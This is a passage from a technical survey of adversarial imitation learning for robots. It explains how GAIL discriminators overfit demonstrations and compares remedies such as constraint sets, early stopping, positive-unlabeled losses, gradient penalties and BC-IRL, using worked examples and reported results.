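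The agent can learn something even when it gets zero reward for everything it does, probably because the researchers put the demonstrations into its replay buffer. The agent could learn from them that some states are worth reaching, and apply this to similar states it reaches itself. The partial success on plain lifting is therefore no evidence that a memorising discriminator still gives useful feedback, and a learning curve that rises for a while doesn't rule out memorisation.

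### Sets on which only irrelevant features differ

TRAIL's first remedy is to give the discriminator two sets of frames that it should not be able to tell apart. These constraint sets, one from the expert and one from the agent, show no task behaviour, so a discriminator that can separate them must be using irrelevant details.

The opening frames of each episode serve this purpose, since neither the expert nor the agent has done much yet. (The video model's trouble with frames of a robot on the ground came from the same part of the recordings.) At each update, the algorithm

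1. draws the usual batches of expert and agent frames,
2. draws further batches from the first ten frames of expert and agent episodes,
3. measures how often the discriminator classifies these opening frames correctly, and
4. if it is right at least half the time, subtracts the objective for the opening frames from the ordinary one.

With $G$ for the ordinary GAIL objective, $s$ for the usual frames and $\hat{s}$ for the opening ones, the discriminator maximises

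$$G(s_E, s_A) - \mathbf{1}\big[\text{accuracy}(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A) \ge \tfrac{1}{2}\big]\, G(\hat{s}_E, \hat{s}_A).$$

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A discriminator that recognises 90% of the opening frames by the blocks' positions is therefore penalised, and training pushes its accuracy on those frames back towards chance. Researchers do not have to list the irrelevant features in advance.

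TRAIL matched the human experts on all four main tasks: lifting a block, stacking blocks, stacking a banana and inserting a block. Plain GAIL failed. An agent trained on the true reward solved only lifting, probably because that reward gives no guidance until the task is complete. TRAIL also worked when the gripper was light in the demonstrations and dark on the agent's robot.

Using 1 to 20 opening frames worked well in two tasks. Performance gradually fell with more, presumably because later frames contain task behaviour. Frames from a robot moving at random worked about as well as opening frames.

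But the constraint was not enough by itself. All the main comparisons also used data augmentation, which randomly crops and rotates the images, changes their brightness and adds noise. On lifting with extra blocks, TRAIL's best reward in the first 12 hours of training was about 180 with augmentation and about 10 without. A version of GAIL got about 30 with augmentation and about 5 without. The constraint and augmentation seem to address different kinds of memorisation.

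The constraint also does not train the discriminator to ignore habits that do not show in the first ten frames. For example, a human operator may pause halfway through a task to think, or move at a speed that the agent's controller does not reproduce.

### Ending an episode when the agent succeeds

The second remedy, actor early stopping, addresses a problem that arises once an agent can lift the block. Many of the agent's frames then show a lifted block, and GAIL labels them all as non-expert, so the discriminator must use some other difference to separate them from the expert's frames.

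Actor early stopping ends each training episode soon after the agent succeeds and starts a new one. Outside an experiment, the algorithm has no success signal, so it uses the discriminator's score instead. It ends the episode when the score has stayed above that episode's median for ten steps in a row.

Suppose an expert's 200-step demonstration shows a lifted block in its last 100 frames, and the agent now lifts the block just as quickly. If the agent's episode also runs for 200 steps, half the frames from each source show a lifted block. The ideal discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere, and GAIL's reward is 0.69 for every frame. If the agent's episode instead ends after ten frames of success, only 10 of its 110 frames, or 9%, show a lifted block. The reward for such a frame becomes $\log(1 + 0.5/0.09) \approx 1.87$, against 0.44 for a frame before the lift. The discriminator can again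 reduce its loss by using whether the block is lifted to tell the two sources apart.

The rule ends individual episodes, but the discriminator and the policy keep updating for the whole run, so the training lengths in the earlier table stay the same. The rule changes which frames carry the agent's label. Since the agent's recorded episodes now leave out most of its successes, the method gives up some of the original aim of matching how often the expert visits each state, and the reward becomes more like a detector of success.

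Żołna and colleagues compared three stopping rules on three tasks: lifting a red cube, putting it in a box and stacking it on a blue one. The agents used GAIL without constraint sets, so the comparison isolates the effect of stopping.

| When the episode ends | Result on lift, box and stack |
|---|---|
| After 50 steps | Very effective where the number suits the task, but no one number suited all three |
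| When the discriminator's score stays high | Human-level performance on all three |
| When the true reward shows success | Clearly the best |

The third rule isn't available in practice, but its results show that better detection of success would help further. Actor early stopping was not enough on harder tasks. GAIL still failed completely at insertion and did badly at lifting with extra blocks. The score-based rule also depends on the discriminator it is meant to protect, so if the discriminator already ignores the block, its score is a poor guide to when the agent has lifted it.

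Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) tested the idea more cleanly in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using a small grid world where an agent follows written instructions, such as going to a yellow key. They used the true reward to remove every successful agent episode from the discriminator's training data, and changed nothing else. With about 2,000 demonstrations of going to a named object, GAIL's success rate rose from 52.3% to 99.5%. On the harder task of putting one object next to another, it rose from 26.9% to 66.7% with about 3,900 demonstrations. So wrongly labelled successes were a large part of the problem, though not all of it.

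They also removed the need for the true reward. An episode in which the agent fetches a key is a success for one instruction but almost certainly a failure for another, so they paired the agent's episodes with wrong instructions before labelling them negative. They also added a second discriminator that learned to tell finished demonstrations from unfinished ones. With these changes, the two success rates were 98.9% and 98.2%. The method needs a task with several possible goals, although a single goal can sometimes be embedded in a larger family.

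### Treating the agent's data as a mixture

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, changed the loss rather than the episodes. They argued that the agent's data are an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures, rather than examples of failure. Positive-unlabeled learning, a branch of statistics, deals with classifiers that have only some known positives and a pool of unknown cases.

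Let $\eta$ be the share of successes in the agent's data. With labelled failures $F$, one could train a discriminator to separate success from failure by minimising

$$-\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[\log D] - (1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_F[\log(1-D)].$$

There are no labelled failures. But if the agent's successes look like the expert's, its data are a share $\eta$ of expert-like frames and a share $1-\eta$ of failures. The failures' part of the loss is therefore the loss on all the agent's data minus the part due to the successes:

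$$-(1-\eta)\,\mathbb{E}_F[\log(1-D)] = -\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D)] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[\log(1-D)].$$

Every quantity on the right is available. Xu and Denil put this expression into the loss with a lower limit, following an existing method for deep networks:

$$L = -\eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[\log D] + \max\big(-\beta,\; -\mathbb{E}_\pi[\log(1-D)] + \eta\,\mathbb{E}_E[\log(1-D)]\big),$$

where $\beta$ is zero or a small positive number.

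Without the limit, a network that memorises can exploit the subtraction. The discriminator from the earlier example outputs 0.999 on the demonstrations and 0.001 on the agent's data, so its ordinary loss is 0.002, which is almost perfect. With $\eta = 0.5$, the second argument of the maximum is $0.001 - 3.454 = -3.453$. This argument is meant to estimate a loss on failures, and the true loss is never negative, so the negative value is a sign of overfitting. When the value falls below $-\beta$, the algorithm reverses the update for that part of the loss, which lowers the scores of the demonstrations and raises those of the agent's data.

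Xu and Denil tested the loss on a two-legged walker, on lifting a banana and on stacking one cube on another, with a discriminator that worked from images. They used 50 demonstrations for the first two tasks and 200 for stacking, all from a trained agent. On the walker, every method came close to the expert. On lifting, the new loss gave near-expert performance and learned much faster than GAIL, even though both used heavy data augmentation. On stacking, GAIL's discriminator began to overfit after 10 million environment steps. The new loss reached a much higher peak performance than GAIL but did not fully solve the task.

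They also repeated the held-out test on the lifting task and added held-out failures. GAIL's discriminator rejected the failures, but it also rejected more and more of the held-out demonstrations. With the new loss, the discriminator accepted all the training and held-out demonstrations and still rejected the failures.

The difficulty is in choosing $\eta$. On lifting, 0.5 worked best. With low values the discriminator classified everything as failure, and with high values it classified everything as success. The right value should also rise as the agent improves, but Xu and Denil kept it fixed. The formulas above show what this costs. Suppose that all expert frames show success and that the agent's successful frames look just like them. An ideal discriminator then gives those frames the following scores:

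| Real share of successes in the agent's data | GAIL | Positive-unlabeled loss with $\eta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The advantage is large at first but disappears once all the data are successes, because the discriminator can then again separate the two sources only by irrelevant details. This would fit the results in the manipulation tasks, where performance eventually levelled off and declined. The 2019 version of the paper describes overfitting as largely eliminated, but the version published in 2020 says that some remains. Xu and Denil suspect that the constantly changing data and the fixed $\eta$ are responsible.

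They also used the same loss with a reward model trained on states with known reward values. In this case, the loss trained a second network to recognise states unlike those in the training set, where the algorithm then set the reward to zero. Without this check, one agent dropped the banana and moved its gripper out of the camera's view, where the reward model still predicted a high reward. The cart in the video-prediction experiment left the picture in a similar way. With the check, the reward went to zero as soon as the gripper left the view.

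### Features that work equally well in every source

A third approach is to find irrelevant features by comparing several sources of data. In *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023) start from a well-known failure of image classifiers, which learn to recognise cows by the grass behind them. They imagine a camera operator who is rewarded by such a classifier and may end up filming grass with no cow in it. An agent with some control over the irrelevant feature can exploit the discriminator's mistake in the same way, and the mistake then creates a false peak.

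Their remedy rests on the idea that a feature that really matters should predict the label equally well in every source. They multiply the discriminator's output by a number $w$, fixed at 1, and check whether any source $e$ would be better off with a different number. The loss for each source becomes

$$L_e + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial L_e(w)}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2,$$

where $L_e$ is the usual cross-entropy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

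Suppose that a dark background correctly identifies the expert in 90% of frames from one source and 60% from another. A discriminator trained on both together would treat the background as 75% reliable and give it a logit of $\log 3 = 1.10$. The best logit for the first source alone is 2.20, or $w = 2$, and for the second it is 0.41, or $w = 0.37$. Both slopes are therefore non-zero, and the penalty discourages use of the background. A feature that is 75% reliable in both sources has zero slope in each, so it incurs no penalty.

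The method assumes that the data come from different settings. Ovinnikov and Buhmann say this condition can be met with demonstrations from several experts or with a replay buffer of data from many earlier versions of the policy. Varied sources help only if the irrelevant feature varies among them. If every expert used the same light-coloured gripper and the agent's is always dark, colour separates expert from agent equally well in every setting and the penalty has no effect. The difference would be visible immediately in the opening frames that TRAIL uses.

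The experiments used joint positions and similar readings, not images, so they do not test the visual problem directly. On a simulated four-legged robot, the new penalty raised GAIL's average return from 2,163 to 4,291, close to the expert's 4,304, while a gradient penalty raised it to 3,292. These agents learned from a replay buffer. With a policy-training algorithm that uses only recent data, all three versions failed on the same robot, and the gradient penalty did better than the new penalty on another robot.

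Results on a simple navigation task were also mixed, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the benefit as consistent. With two discriminator updates per round, GAIL without the penalty beat all four penalised versions. The evidence supports the method for some robots with varied replay data, but not as a general solution.

In a follow-up, *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann kept the demonstrations separate by source instead of pooling them. For a harder test, they froze the learned reward, changed the robot's body mass or the friction of the floor, and trained a new policy from scratch. The penalty improved the true return over much of the range of body-mass changes for three of five robots and did no harm on the other two. They chose the penalty's strength separately for each robot, which is harder to do without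 access to the true reward.

### What later work kept and replaced

Several of the TRAIL researchers carried its ideas over to learning from recorded data alone. In Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, a reward model learned from demonstrations and a large store of unlabelled robot episodes, and a policy then learned from the same recordings. They kept the augmentation and tested both constraint sets and the positive-unlabeled loss. Actor early stopping had no role, since the agent ran no new episodes. They also tried a flat reward of 1 for demonstrations and 0 for everything else, which they describe as equivalent to a completely overfitted reward model. Their average returns on two of the tasks were:

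| Reward | Sliding | Stacking a banana |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 58 | 208 |
| Learned, general regularisation only | 173 | 232 |
| Learned, with constraint sets | 224 | 178 |
| Learned, positive-unlabeled loss | 214 | 257 |
| True reward | 312 | 300 |

The flat reward did much worse than the regularised models on sliding, as expected from the oracle control, but it beat the constraint sets on banana stacking. The positive-unlabeled loss worked best overall and became the default. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023) also used this loss, and removing it significantly reduced performance in some settings.

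For training with fresh experience, Orsini and colleagues found that spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer of the discriminator can amplify its input, worked best overall, and that ordinary dropout and weight decay came close. The positive-unlabeled loss did better on the two tasks with human demonstrations but was sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate. A value of 0.7 for $\eta$ worked well on most tasks, whereas Xu and Denil preferred 0.5. This ranking may not carry over to camera images, because the experiments did not use images and spectral normalisation had failed in the TRAIL experiments once extra blocks were present.

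For images, later researchers have often changed the discriminator's input. *Visual Imitation Learning with Calibrated Contrastive Representation* (2024) uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar codes to images that belong together and different codes to others. *Visually Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning from Videos with Contrastive Learning* (2024) has the discriminator compare pairs of successive codes instead of images. Its method can succeed only if the codes leave out visual differences between the expert's setting and the agent's but keep what the agent needs to complete the task. The network that produces the codes, rather than the discriminator, must then separate relevant from irrelevant features. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2025) also addresses visual robustness in imitation from videos.

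## Rewards that are high only at the demonstrated states

A discriminator that uses only relevant features can still give a reward that is hard to learn from if it outputs nearly 1 for the demonstrated states and nearly 0 for all others. The peaks are in the right places, because the expert visited those states, but the reward does not rise as the agent approaches them.

Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied how such peaks affect off-policy versions of GAIL. These versions store the agent's experience in a replay buffer and reuse it, whereas the original method discards it after each policy update. Their developers reported needing up to a hundred times less practice. Blondé and colleagues found that off-policy GAIL failed almost completely unless they limited how steeply the discriminator's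 output could change.

### How a peak spreads from the reward to the policy

Off-policy GAIL adds a third network, the critic. It estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted sum of learned rewards that the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each round of training

1. updates the discriminator on demonstrations and on pairs from the replay buffer,
2. computes the reward $r$ for a batch of old experience with the updated discriminator,
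3. moves $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q(s', \mu(s'))$, where $s'$ is the next state and $\mu(s')$ the policy's action there, and
4. changes the policy so that its actions have a higher $Q$.

(In practice, the target adds up ten rewards before it uses the critic's estimate.) This policy is deterministic, meaning that it picks a single action in each state. Its weights $\theta$ move in the direction

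$$\nabla_\theta \mu_\theta(s)\; \nabla_a Q(s,a)\big|_{a=\mu_\theta(s)},$$

averaged over states. The second factor is the slope of $Q$ at the action that the policy currently takes. The height of $Q$ does not enter the update at all.

Blondé and colleagues describe an overfitting cascade, which starts when a discriminator overfits the demonstrations and puts narrow peaks in the reward. The target in step 3 contains each reward at full size, so $Q$ develops peaks too, and the policy climbs to a nearby one and stays there. The peaks also disturb the critic's training, because they can appear in both its estimate and its target. The original GAIL instead estimates values from the rewards of whole episodes. Blondé and colleagues expect one peak to matter less there, among hundreds of ordinary rewards.

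Suppose the expert's action in some state was 0.50, and the discriminator outputs 0.999 for actions within 0.01 of that and 0.001 for all others. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is then 6.9 inside the band and 0.001 outside it. If the policy's action is 0.20, the reward around it is flat. But the critic is a network fitted to scattered samples, so it is unlikely to reproduce the band exactly. If it has a small accidental bump at 0.25, that bump may be the only slope near the policy's action. $Q$ can therefore have a false peak even when all the reward's peaks are in the right places.

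### Limiting the slope

A function $f$ is Lipschitz-continuous with constant $k$ if its output never changes by more than $k$ times the change in its input:

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le k\,\|x - x'\|.$$

For a differentiable function, this means the gradient's norm never exceeds $k$. The function is locally Lipschitz-continuous on a region if every point there has a neighbourhood in which the limit holds. Training can only encourage this local version, because it checks the slope at a limited number of sampled points.

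The gradient penalty, which comes from work on image generators, adds a term to the discriminator's loss $L$:

$$L + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \zeta}\big[(\|\nabla_x D(x)\| - k)^2\big].$$

Here $x$ is a state-action pair, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $\zeta$ determines where it applies. Blondé and colleagues used $k = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$. At each update they drew a demonstrated pair and a pair from the replay buffer, and measured the slope at a random point on the straight line between them. The formula penalises slopes both above and below $k$, but penalising only those above $k$ worked about as well.

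An invented example with two discriminators shows why this helps. One has memorised a demonstrated state. The other has a logit of 2 at that state, which falls by 1 for each unit of distance from it.

| Distance from the demonstrated state | Reward, memorised | Reward, limited slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.91 | 2.13 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.001 | 0.13 |

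With the limited slope, an agent at distance 4 earns more reward with each step towards the expert, whereas the memorised reward gives it nothing extra until it arrives.

The example limits the slope of the logit, as Orsini and colleagues did. Blondé and colleagues limited the slope of the probability $D$, which is a weaker restriction near the demonstrations. The slope of GAIL's reward is $\|\nabla D\|/(1-D)$. If $\|\nabla D\|$ is at most 1, the reward's slope can reach 2 where $D = 0.5$ and 100 where $D = 0.99$, so a sharp peak can survive near the demonstrations, where an overfitted discriminator puts one. Blondé and colleagues argue that the agent's own pairs rarely score that high, because their scores start near 0 and ideally end near 0.5. The slope of a $\log D$ reward is $\|\nabla D\|/D$, which can be very large when the agent starts training and its scores are near 0. Blondé and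 colleagues suggest that this is why adding $\log D$ to the reward made their results worse.

### What the penalty changed on simulated robots

Blondé and colleagues tested the penalty on standard simulated robots. The discriminator had at most about 500 expert pairs, which is common for these robots. Each experiment ran with five random seeds for 12 or 48 hours.

Without the gradient penalty, the off-policy agent collected barely any true reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly. Label smoothing, which replaces the expert's label of 1 with a random number between 0.7 and 1.2, helped much more, but the agent still fell far short of the expert. With the penalty, it came close. The gap was large on every task except the easiest, balancing a double pendulum. The experts' average returns were 4,112 on Hopper (a one-legged robot), 6,046 on the two-legged walker and 7,613 on HalfCheetah.

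Blondé and colleagues call the penalty necessary and sufficient in their setting. In the larger comparison by Orsini and colleagues, dropout and weight decay often worked as well as the penalty, which suggests that other safeguards can replace it.

On-policy GAIL, which learns only from fresh experience, gave a different result. It reached peak performance without the penalty, and adding the penalty had mixed effects:

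| Task | Expert's return | Effect of the penalty on on-policy GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,112 | Faster learning |
| Two-legged walker | 6,046 | Faster learning |
| HalfCheetah | 7,613 | Slower learning |
| Ant (four legs) | 6,689 | Slower learning |
| Humanoid | 9,175 | Best performance |

This supports the idea that peaks in the reward harm learning mainly through the critic. But the two versions of GAIL differ in several ways, including the replay buffer and the deterministic policy, and Blondé and colleagues did not measure peaks in $Q$ directly. The cascade is therefore a good explanation of the results, but they did not observe it.

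All the off-policy agents used target smoothing, which adds a little noise to the policy's action when computing the critic's target and so makes $Q$ change less steeply with the action. The agents without a gradient penalty still failed, so smoothing $Q$ in this way was not enough, and the reward itself had to be smooth.

Two alternatives to the usual discriminator reward produced a clearer false peak. One of them, random expert distillation, fits a network to the demonstrations in advance and then rewards the agent for state-action pairs that resemble the demonstrated ones. The reward is frozen, so it cannot overfit further during policy training, but on every task its agents got stuck repeating the same mediocre actions until the episode ended. Once an agent roughly resembled the expert, all its rewards were nearly identical, so it gained little by improving.

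The positive-unlabeled loss led to the same behaviour on Hopper, where the agent stopped improving at a true return of about 1,000. Hopper's true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step the robot stays upright, so 1,000 is roughly what it would get for standing still for a whole episode. The plateau may be partly due to the choice of $\eta$, the assumed share of successes, which Blondé and colleagues set to 0.25, half the value that Xu and Denil preferred.

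### How much smoothness reaches the critic

Blondé and colleagues also prove results about how a limit on the reward's slope carries over to $Q$. The basic argument needs only the triangle inequality. Take a deterministic simulator, and let $M$ be the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two nearby state-action pairs. If the reward's slope is at most $\delta$, a small change now can alter the reward $t$ steps later by at most $\delta M^t$ times its size. Adding up the discounted effects gives

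$$\|\nabla Q\| \le \delta \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} (\gamma M)^t = \frac{\delta}{1 - \gamma M} \quad \text{if } \gamma M < 1.$$

(The 2020 paper states a tighter limit, but its proof bounds the squared length of a sum of vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, which is false in general.)

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $M = 1$, the slope of $Q$ can be up to 100 times that of the reward. With $M = 1.02$, $\gamma M$ exceeds 1 and the sum grows without limit. Walking robots may well be an example of the second case, because a tiny difference in how a foot lands can decide whether the robot falls. A smooth reward therefore removes one source of peaks in $Q$ but does not guarantee a smooth $Q$.

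### Flattening the peaks or building a path to them

Blondé and colleagues describe flatness around the expert's samples as crucial. If so, the best place for the penalty should be right around those samples. They compared three options:

- random points on the lines between expert and agent pairs,
- expert pairs with random noise added, and
- agent pairs with the same noise added.

Applying the penalty along lines between the agent and the expert worked best on the four harder tasks and gave steadier results late in training. Blondé and colleagues think this makes the reward rise gradually from the agent to the expert. The lines also shorten as the agent improves, which concentrates the penalty on the remaining gap. This suggests that the reward's slope between the peaks matters at least as much as the shape of the peaks.

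However, this experiment doesn't show how a penalty with small noise around the expert's samples would have performed. The noise had a variance of 10, or a standard deviation of about 3.2, while the simulator readings ran only from −5 to 5. Most of the noisy points were therefore far from their original pairs, which explains why the second and third options performed almost identically.

Blondé and colleagues also checked how often the slope limit held at the actions the agent took. Their score is 1 where the limit holds and falls towards 0 as the slope exceeds it. The score stayed near 0 without a penalty, between 0.1 and 0.7 with the noisy versions, and close to 1 with the version that used lines. True returns followed the same order and also rose with the score when the researchers varied $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 10.

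### Maximum-entropy rewards on a small map

Narrow peaks also form in inverse reinforcement learning, which aims to recover the expert's reward by inferring one that would explain the expert's behaviour. *BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such rewards can train new policies in situations that the demonstrations do not cover.

Most recent methods use the maximum-entropy model, in which the expert's probability of producing a trajectory $\tau$ grows exponentially with its total reward:

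$$p(\tau) = \frac{e^{R_\psi(\tau)}}{Z}, \qquad L(\psi) = -\mathbb{E}_E[R_\psi(\tau)] + \log Z.$$

Here $\psi$ stands for the weights of the reward network, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The gradient of the loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}_E[\nabla_\psi R_\psi(\tau)] + \mathbb{E}_p[\nabla_\psi R_\psi(\tau)].$$

Each training step therefore raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of other behavior to which the model assigns high probability. The loss can be low once the demonstrations have higher reward than the alternatives, even if the reward doesn't rise steadily on the way to them.

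Szot and colleagues illustrated this with a task in which a point moves across a flat map to a goal in the centre. They used four demonstrations of five steps each, one from each corner. AIRL, a maximum-entropy method, learned a reward shaped like an X, high along the four paths and low everywhere else. BC-IRL, the method Szot and colleagues propose, learned a reward shaped roughly like a smooth hill centred on the goal.

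They then froze each reward and trained a new policy on it for 5 million steps. The table gives the average squared distance from the goal at the end of an episode.

| Reward learned by | Starts as in the demonstrations | New starts |
|---|---|---|
| BC-IRL | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Maximum entropy, with $Z$ computed exactly | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| AIRL | 0.08 | 0.53 |

The exact version shows that errors in estimating $Z$ are not the whole explanation. But the averages are rough, since each comes from three seeds. AIRL's scores had a spread of 0.78, so its average of 0.53 probably reflects an occasional complete failure rather than consistently mediocre performance.

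When Szot and colleagues trained the policy on AIRL's reward for 15 million steps instead of 5 million, it ended at 0.08. All four arms of the X meet at the goal, so an agent that wanders long enough finds an arm and follows it to the goal. The flat reward delayed this policy but did not trap it, and stopping policy training early would have made the reward look worse than it was.

### Training the reward through the policy

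BC-IRL fits the reward to a different aim. Instead of making the demonstrations score highly, it changes the reward so that a policy trained on it acts more like the expert. This is a bilevel problem, with one optimisation inside another:

$$\min_\psi\; \mathbb{E}_E\big[(\mu_{\theta'}(s) - a)^2\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta \hat{J}_\psi(\theta).$$

The inner step, on the right, updates the policy's weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ to increase the expected learned return $\hat{J}_\psi$, with step size $\alpha$. The outer step uses the usual behavioural cloning loss to compare the updated policy's actions with the expert's on the demonstrations, then propagates the error back through the policy update to the reward. This loss trains the reward and never the policy directly. In the experiments, the two steps alternated.

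In a simple example, a policy always outputs one number, currently 0, and the expert's action is 1. The learned reward for action $a$ is $\psi a$, with $\psi = 2$, and the inner step size is $\alpha = 0.1$. The inner step moves the policy to $0 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, which leaves a squared error of 0.64. The derivative of that error with respect to $\psi$ is $2 \times (0.2 - 1) \times 0.1 = -0.16$, so the outer step raises $\psi$ and makes the reward rise more steeply toward the expert's action. Adding 100 to every reward would change none of this, because the policy update depends only on the reward's slope. BC-IRL therefore trains that slope in the states the agent visits while practising, including many that the expert never saw.

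Szot and colleagues next tried a simulated robot arm that had to bring its hand within 10 centimetres of a goal. The 100 demonstrations had goals in a cube 20 centimetres wide. New policies then trained on the frozen rewards with goals from larger cubes, and succeeded at these rates:

| Width of the cube | BC-IRL | AIRL |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm, as in the demonstrations | 100% | 96% |
| 25 cm | 100% | 96% |
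| 40 cm | 100% | 94% |
| 55 cm | 76% | 34% |

The claim that BC-IRL more than doubles the success rate comes from the two hardest settings, which are the last row and a similar test that excluded the original cube (78% for BC-IRL and 34% for AIRL). The gap is small in the other settings. The original cube fills only about 5% of the largest one, so AIRL's reward must have been of some use outside it, but it added nothing over AIRL's old policy, which succeeded 38% of the time in this setting without any new training.

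More demonstrations did not help AIRL on the largest cube, because they all came from the same small cube and did not show the expert anywhere new. AIRL succeeded in 42% of episodes with 5 demonstrations and 38% with 100.

Fu and colleagues designed AIRL to recover a reward that would transfer to an environment with different dynamics, so testing it on new goals does not quite match its purpose. Still, one result in Szot and colleagues' appendix looks like a trap, even though the agent started with a good policy. On goals from the slightly larger cube, with the original goals excluded, AIRL's old policy succeeded 74% of the time with no further training. After fine-tuning on AIRL's frozen reward, it succeeded 5% of the time, although a new policy trained from scratch on such a reward succeeded almost always. Szot and colleagues do not explain the drop. The fine-tuned policy may have varied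 its actions too little to explore, or the update may have been unstable.

BC-IRL is limited because it needs the expert's actions and an inner-step algorithm that passes gradients from the reward to the policy. Szot and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that does this. The inner step cannot use methods that update the policy only through a critic, such as the off-policy algorithm in which Blondé and colleagues found peaks so damaging.

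The gains also shrank when Szot and colleagues added an obstacle to the map. From new starts, BC-IRL's policies ended at a squared distance of 0.79, hardly better than the 0.83 for exact maximum entropy. Even from the original starts, a new policy trained on the final reward reached only 0.62, while the policy trained alongside the changing reward reached 0.08. The final reward may have lost some of the slopes that guided the first policy along its route. Once the policy matches the expert, the loss is lowest for a reward that leaves the policy unchanged, and nothing preserves the slopes in places the policy no longer visits.

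### When a smooth reward is still wrong

A limit on the reward function's slope contains no information about the task. Dividing every reward by 100 makes the slope 100 times smaller without moving any peaks or changing any rankings. A discriminator that recognises the expert by a light-coloured gripper can also satisfy the limit if its reward rises gradually as the gripper gets lighter.

Smoothing can even remove the correct part of a ranking before the incorrect part. In the earlier example of an overfitted video reward, a robot earned 3 per frame for lying on the ground, 0.5 for a clumsy gait and 4 for running. Put these behaviours one unit apart on a line, and allow neighbours to differ by at most 1. The rewards that meet this limit and stay closest to the originals, in squared error, are:

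| | Lying | Clumsy gait | Running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Smoothed reward | 2.83 | 1.83 | 2.83 |

A shallower valley in reward remains between lying down and running, so small policy updates would still push the robot back to the ground. Running also no longer earns more than lying down, so the robot would gain nothing by crossing the valley.

Smoothness thus makes a reward easier to optimise, whether or not its peak corresponds to good behaviour. It probably worked for Blondé and colleagues because their rewards already favoured roughly the right behaviour. Expert and agent were the same simulated robot, and the discriminator received physical readings instead of images. The discriminator also kept learning, so it could lower a peak where the agent settled. Blondé and colleagues measured the policy's true return, but not how well the learned reward ranked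 different behaviours.

BC-IRL goes further, because its loss falls only if slopes in the reward lead the agent towards the expert's actions. Szot and colleagues compared its reward on the obstacle map with two that they wrote by hand. A reward given only at the goal is never wrong, but it didn't get the agent any closer to the goal. BC-IRL's learned slope helped, but a reward for each reduction in distance to the goal, which was written with knowledge of the goal, worked better.

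A penalty that is too strong removes the information along with the peaks. With $k = 0$, the penalty pushes the discriminator towards the same output everywhere. If that output is 0.5, GAIL gives a reward of 0.69 per step for any behaviour, and an agent can increase its return only by prolonging the episode. Blondé and colleagues found that agents learned nothing with $k = 0$ unless $\lambda$ was very small. With $k = 1$, the strongest penalty they tried worked best, so their experiments do not show where it would become harmful. That point will vary between robots, because $k$ is a change in output per unit of input and so depends on the units of the sensor readings.

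### Choosing among rewards that fit equally well

Recent texts attribute the problem to many rewards fitting the same demonstrations. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives this caveat when it describes inverse reinforcement learning as more generalisable than copying actions. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) considers all the rewards consistent with the expert's behaviour. How well a new policy performs in a changed environment depends on which of these rewards the method picks. One approach averages them using a prior, a judgement made in advance about which rewards are plausible, but the paper argues that the most popular prior is biased.

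On the small map, both the X and the hill lead an agent from the corners to the centre, so the four demonstrations give little reason to prefer either. The X is a poor choice among the rewards that fit, and fitting the same demonstrations more closely would not correct it.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the choice explicit within the maximum-entropy model. In that model, if an expert picks one action three times as often as another, the two actions' $Q$ values differ by $\log 3$, or about 1.10, but the values themselves remain unknown. The paper's method, GenPQR, determines them by adding a normalisation, such as a fixed reward for one reference action in every state. It estimates the expert's policy by classification and the $Q$ values by regression, and it recovered rewards more accurately than an earlier method of the same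 kind. The normalisation makes the answer unique, but the demonstrations can't be used to confirm that it is right. They also contain no choices in states the expert never visited, so the estimated policy and the reward derived from it depend there on how the classifier extrapolates.

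## Discriminators trained further than the policy can follow

During adversarial training, a discriminator that keeps learning can lower a false peak while the agent is still on it. But it can also change the reward for unchanged behaviour, or give all of the agent's actions the same reward. Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) studied both problems in *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* by pausing a policy partway through training while its discriminator continued to train.

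### A paused policy and a changing reward

The experiment used Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), a relative of GAIL that teaches simulated humanoids from motion-capture recordings of people. AMP's discriminator receives pairs of successive states and no actions. Diwan and colleagues used 2, 5 or 10 million samples to train a humanoid to walk, then stopped updating the policy and kept training the discriminator. They recorded the rewards from several independent runs of the unchanged policy.

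The rewards varied widely at all three pauses, though less at the later ones. Diwan and colleagues suggest that the discriminator is accurate on the expert's states and the agent's recent states, but more or less arbitrary everywhere else. Early in training, the agent often reaches states outside both sets, but it does so less as its behaviour gets closer to the expert's.

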